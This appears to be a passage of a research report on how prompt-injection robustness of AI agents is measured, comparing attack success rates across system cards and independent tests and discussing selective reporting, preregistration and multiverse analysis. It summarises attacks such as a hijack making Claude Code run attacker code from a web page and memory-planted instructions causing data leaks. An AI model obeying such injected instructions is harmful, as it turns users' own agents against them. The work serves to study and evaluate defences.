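An attack can also be judged by whether the user learns of it. In Malla and Siby's fake-repair attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned the user in 94% of the runs that reached the malicious post, while GPT-5.2 never did. Some of GPT-5.2's apparent resistance was accidental. The researchers read the logs of 26 failed attacks on teams of GPT agents and found that 22 had failed because an agent wrongly believed it lacked a necessary tool. Fixing that bug could make the team more vulnerable.

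The best criterion depends on the decision the test is meant to inform. A developer training a model to resist injections should count an attempted transfer as a failure even if a filter blocked it, because the model may later run without that filter. A bank deciding whether to deploy the complete product has more reason to count the transfers that went through, weighted by the money lost. For an agent that handles medical records, opening the wrong patient's file may be a serious breach even if no data leaves the system.

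## How one model ends up with several published scores

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of breaking Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark of replayed attacks. In September, it reported 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts, on a benchmark with the same name. Neither figure is an error, and Anthropic publishes enough detail for readers to explain much of this gap and of two far wider ones.

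### Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark

| | July system card | September system card |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 28 | 37 |
| Attacks | 1,130 | 1,804 |
| Period of the attacks | First quarter of 2026 | First and second quarters |
| Fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 | Off | On |
| Opus 5, ASR at 1 attempt | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Opus 5, ASR at 15 attempts | 2.0% | 4.8% |

Opus 5 used extended thinking both times, and neither test included injection probes. The larger attack set became available when Anthropic stopped reporting older models that participants had targeted in recent competitions. Anthropic says this added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. (The totals differ by 674, so 670 is probably rounded.) The added attacks changed Opus 5's score.

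The nine new scenarios could explain the whole rise. If every scenario counts equally and the original 28 still averaged 2.0%, the new ones would have to average (37 × 4.8 − 28 × 2.0) / 9, or about 13.5%. That is high for Opus 5 but not implausible for newer attacks. Some of the new attacks may also have been added to the old scenarios, in which case the nine could average less and still account for the rise.

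Fallbacks probably explain only a small part of the difference. On the July benchmark, Opus 4.8 had an ASR of 5.5% at 15 attempts, so it would have to replace Opus 5 in about 80% of the scenarios to raise the average to 4.8%. Anthropic doesn't report Opus 5's fallback share on this benchmark. The share was 23% for Claude Fable 5.1, whose classifiers trigger more readily than Opus 5's, and the same share for Opus 5 would raise the ASR to only about 2.8%. This estimate is rough because fallbacks are concentrated in coding scenarios, where Opus 4.8 may do worse than its average.

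Claude Fable 5's attack success rate at 15 attempts rose from 2.8% in July, according to The Decoder, to 6.5% in September. This was a 2.3-fold increase, similar to the 2.4-fold increase for Opus 5. In September, attacks on Fable 5 succeeded slightly less often when Opus 4.8 answered (1.13%) than when Fable 5 did (1.43%), which also suggests that the attacks were the main cause of the rise.

The published data don't allow a firmer estimate of how much of the difference came from the new coding scenarios and how much from fallbacks. The new scenarios may have triggered extra fallbacks, so the two effects may not simply add up, and rerun noise could also account for some of the difference. Rerunning the original 28 scenarios with fallbacks on would have mostly separated these effects.

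Fable 5's September results are also inconsistent. Any weighted average of 1.13% and 1.43% is above 1.1%, but Anthropic reports an ASR of 0.6% at one attempt. One calculation probably pools all the rollouts, which gives more weight to scenarios with many attacks, while the other weights each scenario equally. If so, the same document reports two accurate one-attempt rates for the same model and benchmark, one about twice the other.

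### Fable 5 in coding

Fable 5's coding results are harder to compare because the June system card doesn't include a test of it. Anthropic tested only Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights without the extra misuse classifiers. Shade succeeded against it in 0.45% of attempts without safeguards and 0.41% with them. In September, the attack success rate against Fable 5 was 9.70% without injection probes and 2.42% with them. The matching figures are the two unprotected rates, 0.45% and 9.70%, which show a 22-fold increase. Comparing 0.41% with 9.70% would mix a protected run with an unprotected one.

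Most of the increase comes from Opus 4.8, which supplied 99% of the valid responses in Fable 5's September test. The June card lists Opus 4.8's own rate as 7.03% with thinking on. Averaging that rate with each model's earlier rate, weighted by the share of requests that fell back to Opus 4.8, gives a prediction for September.

| Model, thinking on, no probes | Rate before fallbacks | Share answered by Opus 4.8 | Predicted rate | September rate |
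|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 57% | 4.2% | 2.68% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.45% (as Mythos 5) | 99% | 7.0% | 9.70% |

The predictions put the models in the right order, but they are too high for Opus 5 and too low for Fable 5. For Opus 5, the classifier may have passed on requests whose attacks were weaker than average. The shortfall for Fable 5 is probably not due to chance. Opus 4.8 also had a rate of 9.77% when it stood in for Fable 5.1, so in two tests it did worse as a stand-in than under its own name. It might have reasoned less in that role, since its rate without thinking was 17.44%, but neither card includes the information needed to check.

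A stronger attacker is an unlikely explanation. Sonnet 5's results with thinking on are so similar in the two cards that Anthropic may have reused them. But Gray Swan redid the mislabelled runs with thinking off, and only 0.15% of attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5, which has no fallback in this test.

Anthropic left Fable 5 out of the June tests because including the classifiers "would conflate safeguards interventions with the model's own response". It also expected the classifiers and fallback to add protection, but in coding they reduced it.

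The change between cards doesn't always go in the same direction.

| Same weights, thinking on, no probes | Mythos 5, June | Fable 5, September |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.45% of attempts, 8 of 40 scenarios | 9.70%, 31 of 40 |
| Desktop | 0.82%, 4 of 14 | 2.50%, 6 of 14 |
| Browser | 29.7%, 71 of 129 | 6.04%, 18 of 110 |

The weights look nearly five times as secure in the September browser test as in the June one, but for the September test Anthropic also changed the set of environments and used attacks it had developed against Claude Opus 4.7. With the stronger version of Shade, Fable 5's coding rate was 86.87% without probes and 34.09% with them. Anthropic's published coding rates for these weights therefore range from 0.41% to 86.87%.

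### Claude Code's auto mode

In Claude Code, auto mode's classifier replaces most permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Trajectory ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, Fable 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on.

Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, to execute an attacker's code when the user had only asked for a summary of a web page. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* puts his success rate at up to 80%. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (2026) reports that the main attack worked in three of five runs, and that a variant worked in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in another. Rehberger cautioned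 that these samples are too small to give a general attack success rate.

The samples are large enough to rule out chance as the cause of the gap. The 95% confidence interval for three successes in five runs is about 15% to 95%. For zero successes in 720 attempts, the upper limit is about 0.5% if the attempts are independent. If every scenario always gives the same result, the test has only 72 distinct cases and the limit is about 5%. Under either assumption, the interval doesn't overlap with the one for the five runs.

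The two tests differed in several settings:

| | Trajectory Labs | Rehberger |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Optimised against Opus 4.7, then replayed | Aimed at Opus 5 in auto mode |
| Attacker's goal | Data theft, financial fraud, phishing and similar harm | Running code on the user's machine |
| Software | Versions available on 17 July | Published on 26 August |
| Size | 72 scenarios, ten runs each | Five runs per configuration |

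The two results also measure different quantities. Trajectory's 0% is an average over a collection of attacks, while Rehberger's 60% to 80% is the success rate of one attack, which he reported because it worked. Suppose one attack in a thousand works 80% of the time and the rest never work. The average success rate is then 0.08%, and a test of 72 attacks would probably miss the one that works. Both results can be right, but a company that expects an attacker to study its setup should give more weight to Rehberger's.

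Trajectory's test is also weak evidence about auto mode itself, because attacks on the Claude models almost never succeeded even without it. With permission checks bypassed and no added safeguards, an average of 0.09% of attempts succeeded, which is consistent with two successes in 2,160 attempts across the three models. The test is more informative about automatic review, the safeguard in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review, or about 137 and 42 times out of 720.

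Anthropic's article includes two other failure rates for auto mode. Apollo Research, a safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 7% of them, down from 12% before Anthropic strengthened it. In a separate study, testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw, while auto mode failed to block 11% of the same commands. Both tests start with a dangerous action that the classifier has to catch, whereas in Trajectory's test the attack first had to get past the model. A writer could accurately report auto mode's failure rate as 0%, 7% or 11%.

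Willison wanted more independent confirmation of the 0 in 720 result and suggested malicious third-party software packages as a possible attack route. The success criterion may also be in dispute. The Next Web reports that Anthropic told Rehberger the behaviour was working as designed. If a vendor doesn't count an outcome as a failure of its safeguard, a test that uses the vendor's definition could omit it.

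### What developers disclose

Of the three developers in VentureBeat's comparison from early 2026, only Anthropic had published success rates by number of attempts, but all three used outside testers. Anthropic named Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo. OpenAI referred to more than 400 external testers, and Google named the UK institute, Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode. An outside evaluation of GPT-5.2 by Promptfoo found that the jailbreak success rate rose from a 4.3% baseline to 78.5% over several turns of conversation.

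Anthropic's cards include such figures for some newer OpenAI and Google models. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% for 15. The smaller variants, Terra and Luna, score 30.4% and 43.9% for 15 attempts. These results are useful, but Anthropic, a competitor, chose the benchmark and published the chart. Rivals' endpoints may also have extra safeguards, and Anthropic discloses that its July result for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable because participants had attacked that model in the competition.

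Anthropic's own tests change too often to give a clear trend. In June, it reported an ASR of 4.8% for Mythos 5 on an older Gray Swan benchmark, with 100 attempts in each of 19 scenarios. It retired that benchmark in July because its models were close to the best possible score. In September, it also reported 4.8% for Opus 5, but on a different benchmark with 15 attempts, so the matching scores don't mean that the two models are equally secure. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and the model's system card, which Mowshowitz reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), again has a section on prompt injection.

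Suppose one developer describes its model as "99% robust" and another reports an attack success rate (ASR) of "2% at 15 attempts". If the first claim means that 1% of single attempts succeed, that model's ASR at 15 attempts could be anywhere from 1% to 14%, depending on how much the chance of success varies between scenarios. Likewise, the second model's ASR at one attempt could be anywhere from 0.13% to 2%. Either model could therefore be more secure at either number of attempts, even if both were tested on identical attacks.

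Attack success rates measured with different numbers of attempts can sometimes be ranked. In the July test, a single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often (3.1%) than 15 attempts on Opus 5 (2.0%). Extra attempts can't lower the rate, so Opus 5 did better at both 1 and 15 attempts on that benchmark. This inference works only when the model tested with fewer attempts has the higher rate. It can't rank "99% robust" against "2% at 15 attempts", because there the model tested with fewer attempts has the lower rate.

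Wording also changes the impression a result gives. An advertisement for Sol could call it "97% robust" and a competitor's could call it "broken 20% of the time", and both would accurately summarize the same test.

### The arithmetic of selective reporting

A team that runs several versions of a test and publishes only the lowest attack success rate (ASR) can report a better score without making the system more secure. If the true ASR is 20% and each run has 100 independent cases, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or 4 percentage points. The lowest of eight independent runs will be, on average, 1.42 standard errors below the true rate, or about 14%.

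| Runs to choose from | Average lowest ASR, 100 cases per run | Average lowest ASR, 400 cases per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 17.7% | 18.9% |
| 4 | 15.9% | 17.9% |
| 8 | 14.3% | 17.2% |
| 16 | 12.9% | 16.5% |

Just three settings with two options each give eight configurations. If a company tests a useless safeguard in all eight and publishes the lowest result, the safeguard will seem to have cut the ASR from 20% to 14%. The usual significance test offers limited protection. Each run has about a 2.5% chance of falling significantly below 20% by luck, so the chance that at least one of eight does is 1 − 0.975^8, or 18%. Similarly, an attack developer who publishes the highest of the eight results will report about 26% on average.

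The calculation assumes fresh cases in every run. A team that reruns the same 100 cases gets less varied scores to choose from, because some cases nearly always succeed or fail. If 62% of the variation comes from differences between cases, as in Jia and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-8B with thinking, the lowest score in eight reruns averages about 16.5%.

Larger tests reduce this effect, but they don't help when the configurations really differ. In the SADF tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 640 runs in each of four agent frameworks, the ASRs averaged 20.3% and the lowest was 11.9%. If the frameworks didn't really differ and the runs were independent, the lowest of the four ASRs would average about 18.7%. Most of the gap between 11.9% and the average would therefore remain however many times the tests were repeated. A published score of 11.9% would be reproducible, and would mislead only readers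 who took it as typical of the model.

### Deliberate selection, unconscious selection and difference of purpose

A team may knowingly publish an unrepresentative result and leave out the others. It may also select results unconsciously, for example by rechecking its scorer only when the attack success rate looks wrong. Two honest teams may also publish different scores because they are trying to answer different questions. Readers can't tell which of these happened from the published percentage alone.

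The tests in the three Anthropic comparisons differ mainly in purpose. The June coding test measured a model, while the September test measured a product. Trajectory measured how often a collection of borrowed attacks worked, while Rehberger wanted to show that a working attack existed, which takes only one success. Such a demonstration is meant to use an attack chosen because it works, and this is misleading only if someone quotes the attack's success rate as an average.

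The evidence doesn't show that Anthropic deliberately selected flattering results. Its September changes more than doubled the attack success rate for Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark and multiplied the coding rate for Fable 5's weights by about 22. It also published the stronger coding attacker's 90.93% success rate against Opus 5, and explained the fallbacks that made Fable 5.1 look worse than the older Sonnet 5. A company trying to hide bad results could easily have avoided all of these. The auto mode announcement is more promotional, and puts a 0% result for Claude beside a 5.83% result for a competitor. But it states that the attacks came from an older Claude model and that the test left out both companies' browser safeguards.

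Unconscious selection is harder to exclude, because the evidence would be in unpublished runs. A company that commissions several tests can announce only the most favourable one, and outsiders wouldn't know about the rest. Some results in the wider literature fit this pattern. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had an ASR near zero in their developers' own tests, and the jailbreak study that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised used 392 tries for its own method and one for a rival's. In both cases the choice of test favoured the people who made it. Unconscious selection would produce this result, but so would deliberate selection or inexperience with strong attacks. Telling them apart requires a list of every run a team made, published or not.

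## Preregistration: fixing the choices in advance

Before collecting data, researchers who preregister a study post their hypotheses, design and planned analysis on a website that records the date, so readers can see what they planned to run. They follow the plan as closely as they can and list every departure from it in the final paper. *Preregistering NLP Research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) explains that this separates confirmatory work, which tests a prediction made in advance, from exploratory work, which looks for patterns and needs no registration. In a stricter version, the registered report, a journal reviews the plan and promises to publish the study whatever the results.

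### The record in medicine and psychology

Medical researchers set up the first trial registries in the 1960s to help recruit patients. The World Medical Association now requires researchers to register every clinical study in a public database before recruiting the first participant. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) traces the modern system of large, preregistered trials to disasters such as thalidomide, which followed a period when regulators took the absence of harm in small trials as evidence of safety. It argues that AI safety evaluation is still at that earlier stage.

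Psychologists adopted preregistration after a replication crisis. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration repeated a set of published experiments. Statistically significant results had appeared in 97% of the originals but appeared in only 36% of the repeats, and the effects were about half as large. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, cites early evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. Less selective reporting would produce that pattern, but researchers choose whether to preregister, so part of the difference may come from the kinds of teams and questions involved.

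Preregistration often fails because the plan is vague. Researchers can't foresee every decision, and each gap leaves them free to choose after seeing the data. They can also depart from the plan without saying so, which readers will notice only if they compare the plan with the paper. A dishonest researcher can register a study that has already finished.

### What a security plan would fix

Vaccaro's template for experiments on AI agents includes entries for exact model versions, full prompts, retry limits, and rules for malformed or refused output. It also includes the number of prompts and models the team tried beforehand, because results from a prompt chosen as the best of several are weaker evidence than results from the first prompt written. A security test needs several more entries, such as the attacker's budget.

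Suppose a team wants to know whether a classifier that screens tool results protects an email assistant. "We will test whether the classifier improves security" would leave nearly every choice open. A usable plan might look like this:

| Item | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Model | One exact version identifier; thinking explicitly on; no fallback model |
| Agent framework | One commit (a saved version of the code) |
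| Tools | Read mail, send mail, search contacts; order shuffled with a published key |
| System prompt | Full text attached |
| Safeguards | Classifier on in one arm and off in the other; no others active |
| Attempt budget | Ten per scenario in each arm, by an adaptive attacker that sees the agent's replies but not the classifier's scores |
| Success criterion | Code finds the secret, in plain text or a listed encoding, in a message delivered to the attacker |
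| Failed runs | Rerun once after a crash or server error, then mark as inconclusive; report the ASR with and without these runs |
| Repeat runs | Three full campaigns, restarting the attacker each time |
| Primary comparison | Difference in ASR at 10 between the arms on the same 200 scenarios, with a 95% interval from resampling scenarios |
| Secondary outcome | Share of 100 harmless tasks completed in each arm |
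| Stopping rule | End a scenario at the first success; otherwise complete all three campaigns, whatever the early results |

Before registering the test, the team should check that it has enough scenarios to detect the effect they expect. If the classifier changes the outcome in a fifth of the scenarios and lowers the ASR by ten points, one campaign has a margin of error of about six points. A team hoping to detect a three-point improvement would need more scenarios.

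If a language model scores the runs, the plan also has to specify which model, its scoring instructions and the unit it scores, such as a single tool call or a whole run. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) lists these among the choices that can make an analysis of agent transcripts impossible to reproduce.

A pilot helps catch mistakes before the plan is fixed. In the pilot for *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), which studies how AI agents influence one another, none of the 36 Claude and GPT agents read a crucial message, because the notification arrived after they had decided to submit their work. The team changed the timing and then posted a cryptographic hash of the harness code before the main run. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Changing even one character of the file would almost certainly change the hash, so readers can check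 that the published code is the code the team committed to.

*The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (Moutesidis, 2026) shows how to handle failed runs and deviations from the plan. The study measures an agent's skill at finding vulnerabilities, but its rules would also suit a test of resistance. A run could be excluded only for an infrastructure failure and had to be replaced by another in the same arm. None of the 20 runs needed replacing. The paper lists six deviations, including a safety instruction added to both arms after run 11. An earlier pilot with three runs per arm had seemed to separate the two arms cleanly, but chance alone would produce that result in one comparison out of ten.

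Some agent security studies already fix many of these choices in advance, as Bounite and Iklassov did for their final matched-key test. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) fixed the tasks, five combinations of defences, two repeats and a limit of ten steps before running 410 rollouts. This plan limited what the researchers could change during the study, but they had already explored the tasks, so the study did not test the defences on unfamiliar cases.

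### Committing to a model that doesn't exist yet

Ordinary preregistration works best when the data don't exist yet. A released language model is always available, so a researcher can try hundreds of configurations in private, find one that gives the desired result and then register it. To prevent this, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers develop the method on current models, register it with a rule for which future models qualify, and run the real test on the first qualifying model released afterwards. Nobody outside the developer can tune a configuration to that model before registering, because they can't query it yet. A configuration tuned to an older model's quirks may not work on the new one.

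Thomas and colleagues used two labelling tasks in which the effect a dishonest researcher wants to find is absent. In one, a model labels 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by AI or not. The reviews predate public chatbots, so the right answer is always no. In the other, a model compares 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and identifies the day with fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time, so a finding that people ate less on the second day would be false.

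The researchers tried 11 configurations, which varied the prompt's wording, the randomness of the output and whether the model saw items one at a time or in batches of ten. They counted a combination of model and configuration as a "hack" if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or the second day as lower in at least 53% of the diary pairs. They first ran everything on 14 existing models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, registered the protocol on 25 March 2026, and then tested six models released later. The table pools all 20 models. The last column, calculated from the published results, is the share of usable combinations that were hacks.

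| Task | Hacks | Failed on the next model | Carried over | Hacks among all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (73.9%) | 6 (26%) | 12% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (72.7%) | 12 (27%) | 24% |

Most of these cases involve models already public at registration. The registered test used Grok 4.20, released six days later. Seven configurations had hacked the previous model, GPT 5.4, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 49% to 97%. The registration had not listed GPT 5.4 among the existing models, but leaving it out would not have weakened the result, because all five configurations that hacked the model before it, GPT 5.3, also failed on Grok 4.20.

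The main percentages should be read against the table's last column. On the diaries, a configuration that had hacked one model was barely more likely than any other to hack the next (27% against 24%). The protocol therefore removed almost all the benefit of searching, but the result also suggests that many of the diary hacks were noise. Someone answering by coin flip would score at least 53% on 100 pairs about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues note that statistical significance would require 59%, which only two of the 184 usable combinations reached. The reviews are better evidence about deliberate tuning. On them, a configuration that had hacked one model was about twice as likely as an average one to hack the next, so some of the tuning carried over.

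At least 60% of hacks still failed when the imagined researcher chose a configuration more cleverly, for example by registering the one with the highest false rate on the latest model. Real effects, which the team created by resampling the diaries, were about as easy to detect on the next model as in a second test on the same model. The median wait for a new model was about ten days. Waiting for a newer model would not be enough without committing in advance, because at least one configuration produced a hack on four of the six later models, and a researcher who hadn't committed could have searched for it.

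Although the study did not test agents or attacks, its protocol would suit a safeguard developer, who could register the safeguard's settings and then test them on the next public model. It offers less protection when a company tests its own model, because its staff can use the model long before release. The plan should also let the attacks adapt, since old attack texts alone might fail on the new model whether or not the safeguard worked.

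### A measurement that failed its own test

*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) describes a project in which preregistered tests exposed an unreliable measuring instrument. Zhu and Zhang wanted to know whether a language model could predict from part of a worked solution whether the final answer would be right. They first registered tests of whether the model's judgements were repeatable. The model failed in two separate campaigns, so the main study never began.

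In one campaign, the model's scores ranked four solutions to each problem. When the researchers repeated the requests in the same session, the median correlation between the two rankings was 0.400, where 1 means an identical order, but the plan required 0.90. In the other campaign, they sent 100 byte-identical requests a day later, each asking for a ranking of ten items. Only 78 rankings were identical, and the plan required 99. Every request in these runs arrived and every answer had a valid format, so technical failures did not cause these results.

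The first failure came largely from the task. In about 84% of problems, the four solutions were all right or all wrong, so there was little to rank. The typical gap between the two closest scores was about 3 × 10^−10, while a score typically moved by 0.007 when repeated. More sampling would not have helped. The measurement failed in all 500 repetitions of a simulation with 748,000 calls per repetition.

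The registered plan kept Zhu and Zhang from choosing a more favorable measure. In the same 100 replays, the model's top choice matched 95% of the time, and the order of any two items matched 98.6% of the time. Either figure could have supported a claim that the judge was nearly stable.

The researchers also made a serious mistake in the plan by setting both thresholds without measuring the noise. They estimate that a pilot of about a thousand calls, 2% of the total, would have shown that neither threshold was reachable. They now recommend measuring the noise first, then simulating how often a reliable and an unreliable instrument would pass, and then setting the threshold. In follow-up tests across four providers, identical requests gave identical rankings 74% to 88% of the time, and waiting a day made no difference. On a private server, the figure was 98.7% when the server was quiet and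 89% under load.

Researchers testing agent security could easily repeat the mistake. Jia and colleagues found that two runs of an AgentDojo suite can disagree on up to 35% of cases, so a plan that required 99% identical verdicts between runs would fail before researchers tested any defence.

### The debate in language-technology research

When van Miltenburg and colleagues proposed preregistration for language-technology research in 2021, they found only four papers in the field's main archive that mentioned it. They argue that preregistration adds little work because a careful team has to write down its method anyway. They also argue that registered reports would make null results easier to publish. For projects that start from existing data, they suggest registering a follow-up on a new test set.

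Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, reply with a dialogue between two invented philosophers. The sceptic points out that most researchers reuse public datasets, so they can explore the data first and register what they have already found. Rewarding registration could also push students towards safe hypotheses. Researchers might rush to register ideas to claim them, and they might try harder to obtain a result they have publicly predicted. These are mostly predictions about behaviour, supported by little measurement. Søgaard and colleagues conclude that researchers should register only work in which a false result would be harmful, such as medical or legal decision systems. They argue that errors elsewhere do less harm because other teams can quickly repeat the experiments.

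By that standard, a test used to decide whether an agent may handle a bank's payments clearly calls for preregistration, while a first search for new kinds of attack does not.

Another objection is that experiments on language models are too cheap for registration to matter, since anyone can run another for a dollar. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it easier to search for a favourable configuration and hide the rest. Publishing the code doesn't solve this, because it lets others reproduce the final configuration without showing them the discarded ones. This reply is convincing, but it doesn't answer the sceptic's point about exploring before registering. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to disclose their pilots, which depends on their honesty. Testing on a future model or on scenarios a third party has kept secret depends on it much less.

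### Attackers who don't follow a script

The main objection to preregistration in security research is that a good attacker improvises, as Nasr and colleagues did when they broke most of the 12 defences they tested. If they had listed every attack text in advance, they would have reproduced the earlier, flattering results instead of overturning them.

A preregistered plan can fix the conditions of an attack without fixing its content. *AgentRedBench* (2026) gives an adaptive attacker exactly three attempts and compares it with replaying the first attack three times. The number of attempts is the same, but the adaptive attacker can write anything in the second and third. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that results from human attackers can depend on who is in the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use. A plan can specify all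 of these, along with the attackers' hours, what they know about the defence, the scoring rules and when the test ends.

Skill still varies, so another team with the same budget might do better. Søgaard and colleagues note that, in research generally, one good result can show that a method sometimes works, but showing that it never works would require trying every setting. Claiming that a defence can't be broken means claiming that attacks on it never work, and a registered test can show only that a particular team failed within a particular budget.

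An attacker may also succeed in a way the scorer doesn't detect. Singh and Srinivasa's fixed scorer missed three leaks of a secret, which they found by decoding the messages afterwards. They kept the original verdicts and reported the decoded leaks separately. Both results belong in the paper, because a working attack is worth defending against even if no one predicted it.

### Bad plans and private plans

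Preregistration doesn't fix a badly designed test. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) planted a malicious instruction in agents' memory and later asked them only to draft an email. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 leaked nothing in 40 runs each, but they hardly sent any email. When Leong asked them to send the email in an exploratory follow-up, they leaked data in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs, respectively. A team that had registered only the first version would have faithfully reported an attack success rate of 0% for all three. Leong had registered 115 comparisons for another part of the study, but a bug in the memory tool still made the earlier results for commercial models too low.

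A result can also meet its preregistered thresholds and still show less than it appears to. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, fixed five thresholds before training a detector for malicious banners in screenshots. The detector ranked a screenshot with such a banner above a clean one 99.8% of the time. Controls added later showed that it could not reliably tell a malicious banner from one containing gibberish, so it may have learned mainly to detect banners. By labelling these controls exploratory, the team could correct its interpretation while making clear that it had not planned them in advance.

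Any single configuration is partly arbitrary, even if a team commits to it in advance. Vaccaro suggests registering a set of configurations and a rule for combining their results.

Private registration leaves a larger loophole. A developer could register eight plans, keep them all private and publish only the one that produced the lowest ASR. The published plan would really predate the test, but selection would lower the reported ASR as much as if the developer had registered nothing. Thomas and colleagues point to two partial safeguards. AsPredicted blocks near-identical submissions, and the Open Science Framework makes registrations public after a delay. Neither applies to a plan that a company keeps on its own servers. A customer or regulator could reduce this risk further by accepting only tests that are listed in a public register and run by an outside tester whose contract requires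 every result to be published.

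## Multiverse analysis: reporting every reasonable configuration

Preregistration commits a team to one configuration, but another reasonable one might have given the opposite result. A multiverse analysis reports the results of every reasonable configuration, so readers can see whether a conclusion depends on an arbitrary choice.

### The method in psychology

Psychologists introduced the term "multiverse analysis" in 2016, when they re-analysed a study of whether fertility affects women's religious and political attitudes. They listed the original team's data-processing choices, such as which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile and whether a woman who is dating counts as single. They found reasonable alternatives for each choice and dropped inconsistent combinations, which left 120 ways to process the data from the first of the study's two surveys. The original paper had reported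 a statistically significant effect on religiosity in that survey, but only seven of the 120 versions produced one.

A specification curve shows the results of a multiverse analysis as a graph. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) sorts the results from lowest to highest and plots them, with marks under each point to show which choices produced it. Its main example is a paper reporting that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Simonsohn and colleagues found 1,728 reasonable ways to analyse the data, with estimates ranging from one fewer death to 12 more. Most estimates agreed with the paper's direction, but only 37 analyses found a statistically significant effect in that direction. The journal had printed four critiques, each with its own preferred analysis, and Simonsohn and colleagues point out that nearly 1,700 analyses could each have been the basis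 for a critique.

All 1,728 results come from the same storms, so they aren't independent evidence. To test them jointly, Simonsohn and colleagues shuffle the names among the hurricanes and recalculate the whole curve. Shuffling removes any real link between names and deaths, so repeating this many times shows what curves look like when names have no effect.

### Machine learning and social science

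In *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022) brought the method to machine learning, where many settings are continuous, so nobody can run every value. They ran a small sample of configurations and fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result of an untried configuration from similar ones and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. They then ran the configurations expected to reduce the total uncertainty most, refitted the model, and repeated the process. An ordinary search for the best settings would instead concentrate on regions with good results and leave the rest unexplored.

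Their first case was a dispute about whether Adam, a popular algorithm for training neural networks, does worse than an older one called SGD with momentum. They tested 96 configurations. SGD did better over a wide range of learning rates (the size of each training step) and Adam did better outside it, so either side could have supported its view with a valid experiment.

The second case used 224 training runs to test whether larger training batches make a network less accurate on new data. Bell and colleagues found no consistent evidence of this after accounting for the learning rate. Their test favoured an interaction between batch size and learning rate by less than two to one, which is weak support. The choice of dataset seemed to explain most of the variation, but probably only because every network failed on one of the three datasets. An agent test could mislead in the same way if one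 framework broke a model's tool calls, because the choice of framework would then look like the most important security setting.

Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, re-analysed three published studies from computational social science, one of which had tested two hypotheses.

| Original finding | Combinations | Result of the multiverse analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Media in countries that trade more with China cover it more | 144 | Every estimate obtained was positive, though some intervals included zero |
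| Helpful children are more likely to have friends in class | 324 | All but 5 combinations supported it |
| Children who are similarly helpful are more likely to be friends | 324 | Only 47 combinations supported it |
| Politicians from left-leaning German parties signal more warmth | 960 | Most estimates agreed in direction |

The finding about similar children was fragile and depended heavily on how the researchers measured similarity. Even with the original measure, it held in only 41 of 162 combinations, and with an alternative measure it held in 6 of 162. This was partly because the re-analysis lost data. Its automatic quality checks sometimes kept as few as three of the original 12 classrooms, which widened the intervals. The re-analysis therefore casts doubt on the finding but does not refute it.

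Some combinations produced no result. In the study of politicians, one language model left more than half of the texts unclassified, and Linde and colleagues found that such failures were spread unevenly across the parties. They argue that published studies rarely mention these failures and that a multiverse analysis should report them. The equivalent in a security test would be inconclusive runs.

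### The nearest studies in AI

No published agent security study appears to be a full multiverse analysis. Wu and colleagues tested every pairing of framework and model, but only with each framework's recommended settings.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) applied a specification curve to agents, but without an attacker. Six models answered questions from tests of bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), both directly and through three agent frameworks, producing 60,112 scored answers. The preregistered plan lists 29 researcher degrees of freedom. The main curve varies three of them, all analysis choices, in 18 combinations: which tests to include, which models to include, and how to treat answers that the scorer couldn't read. An exploratory curve varies nine in 384 combinations. Elsewhere in the study, detecting refusals by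 keyword instead of with a judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five exploratory findings.

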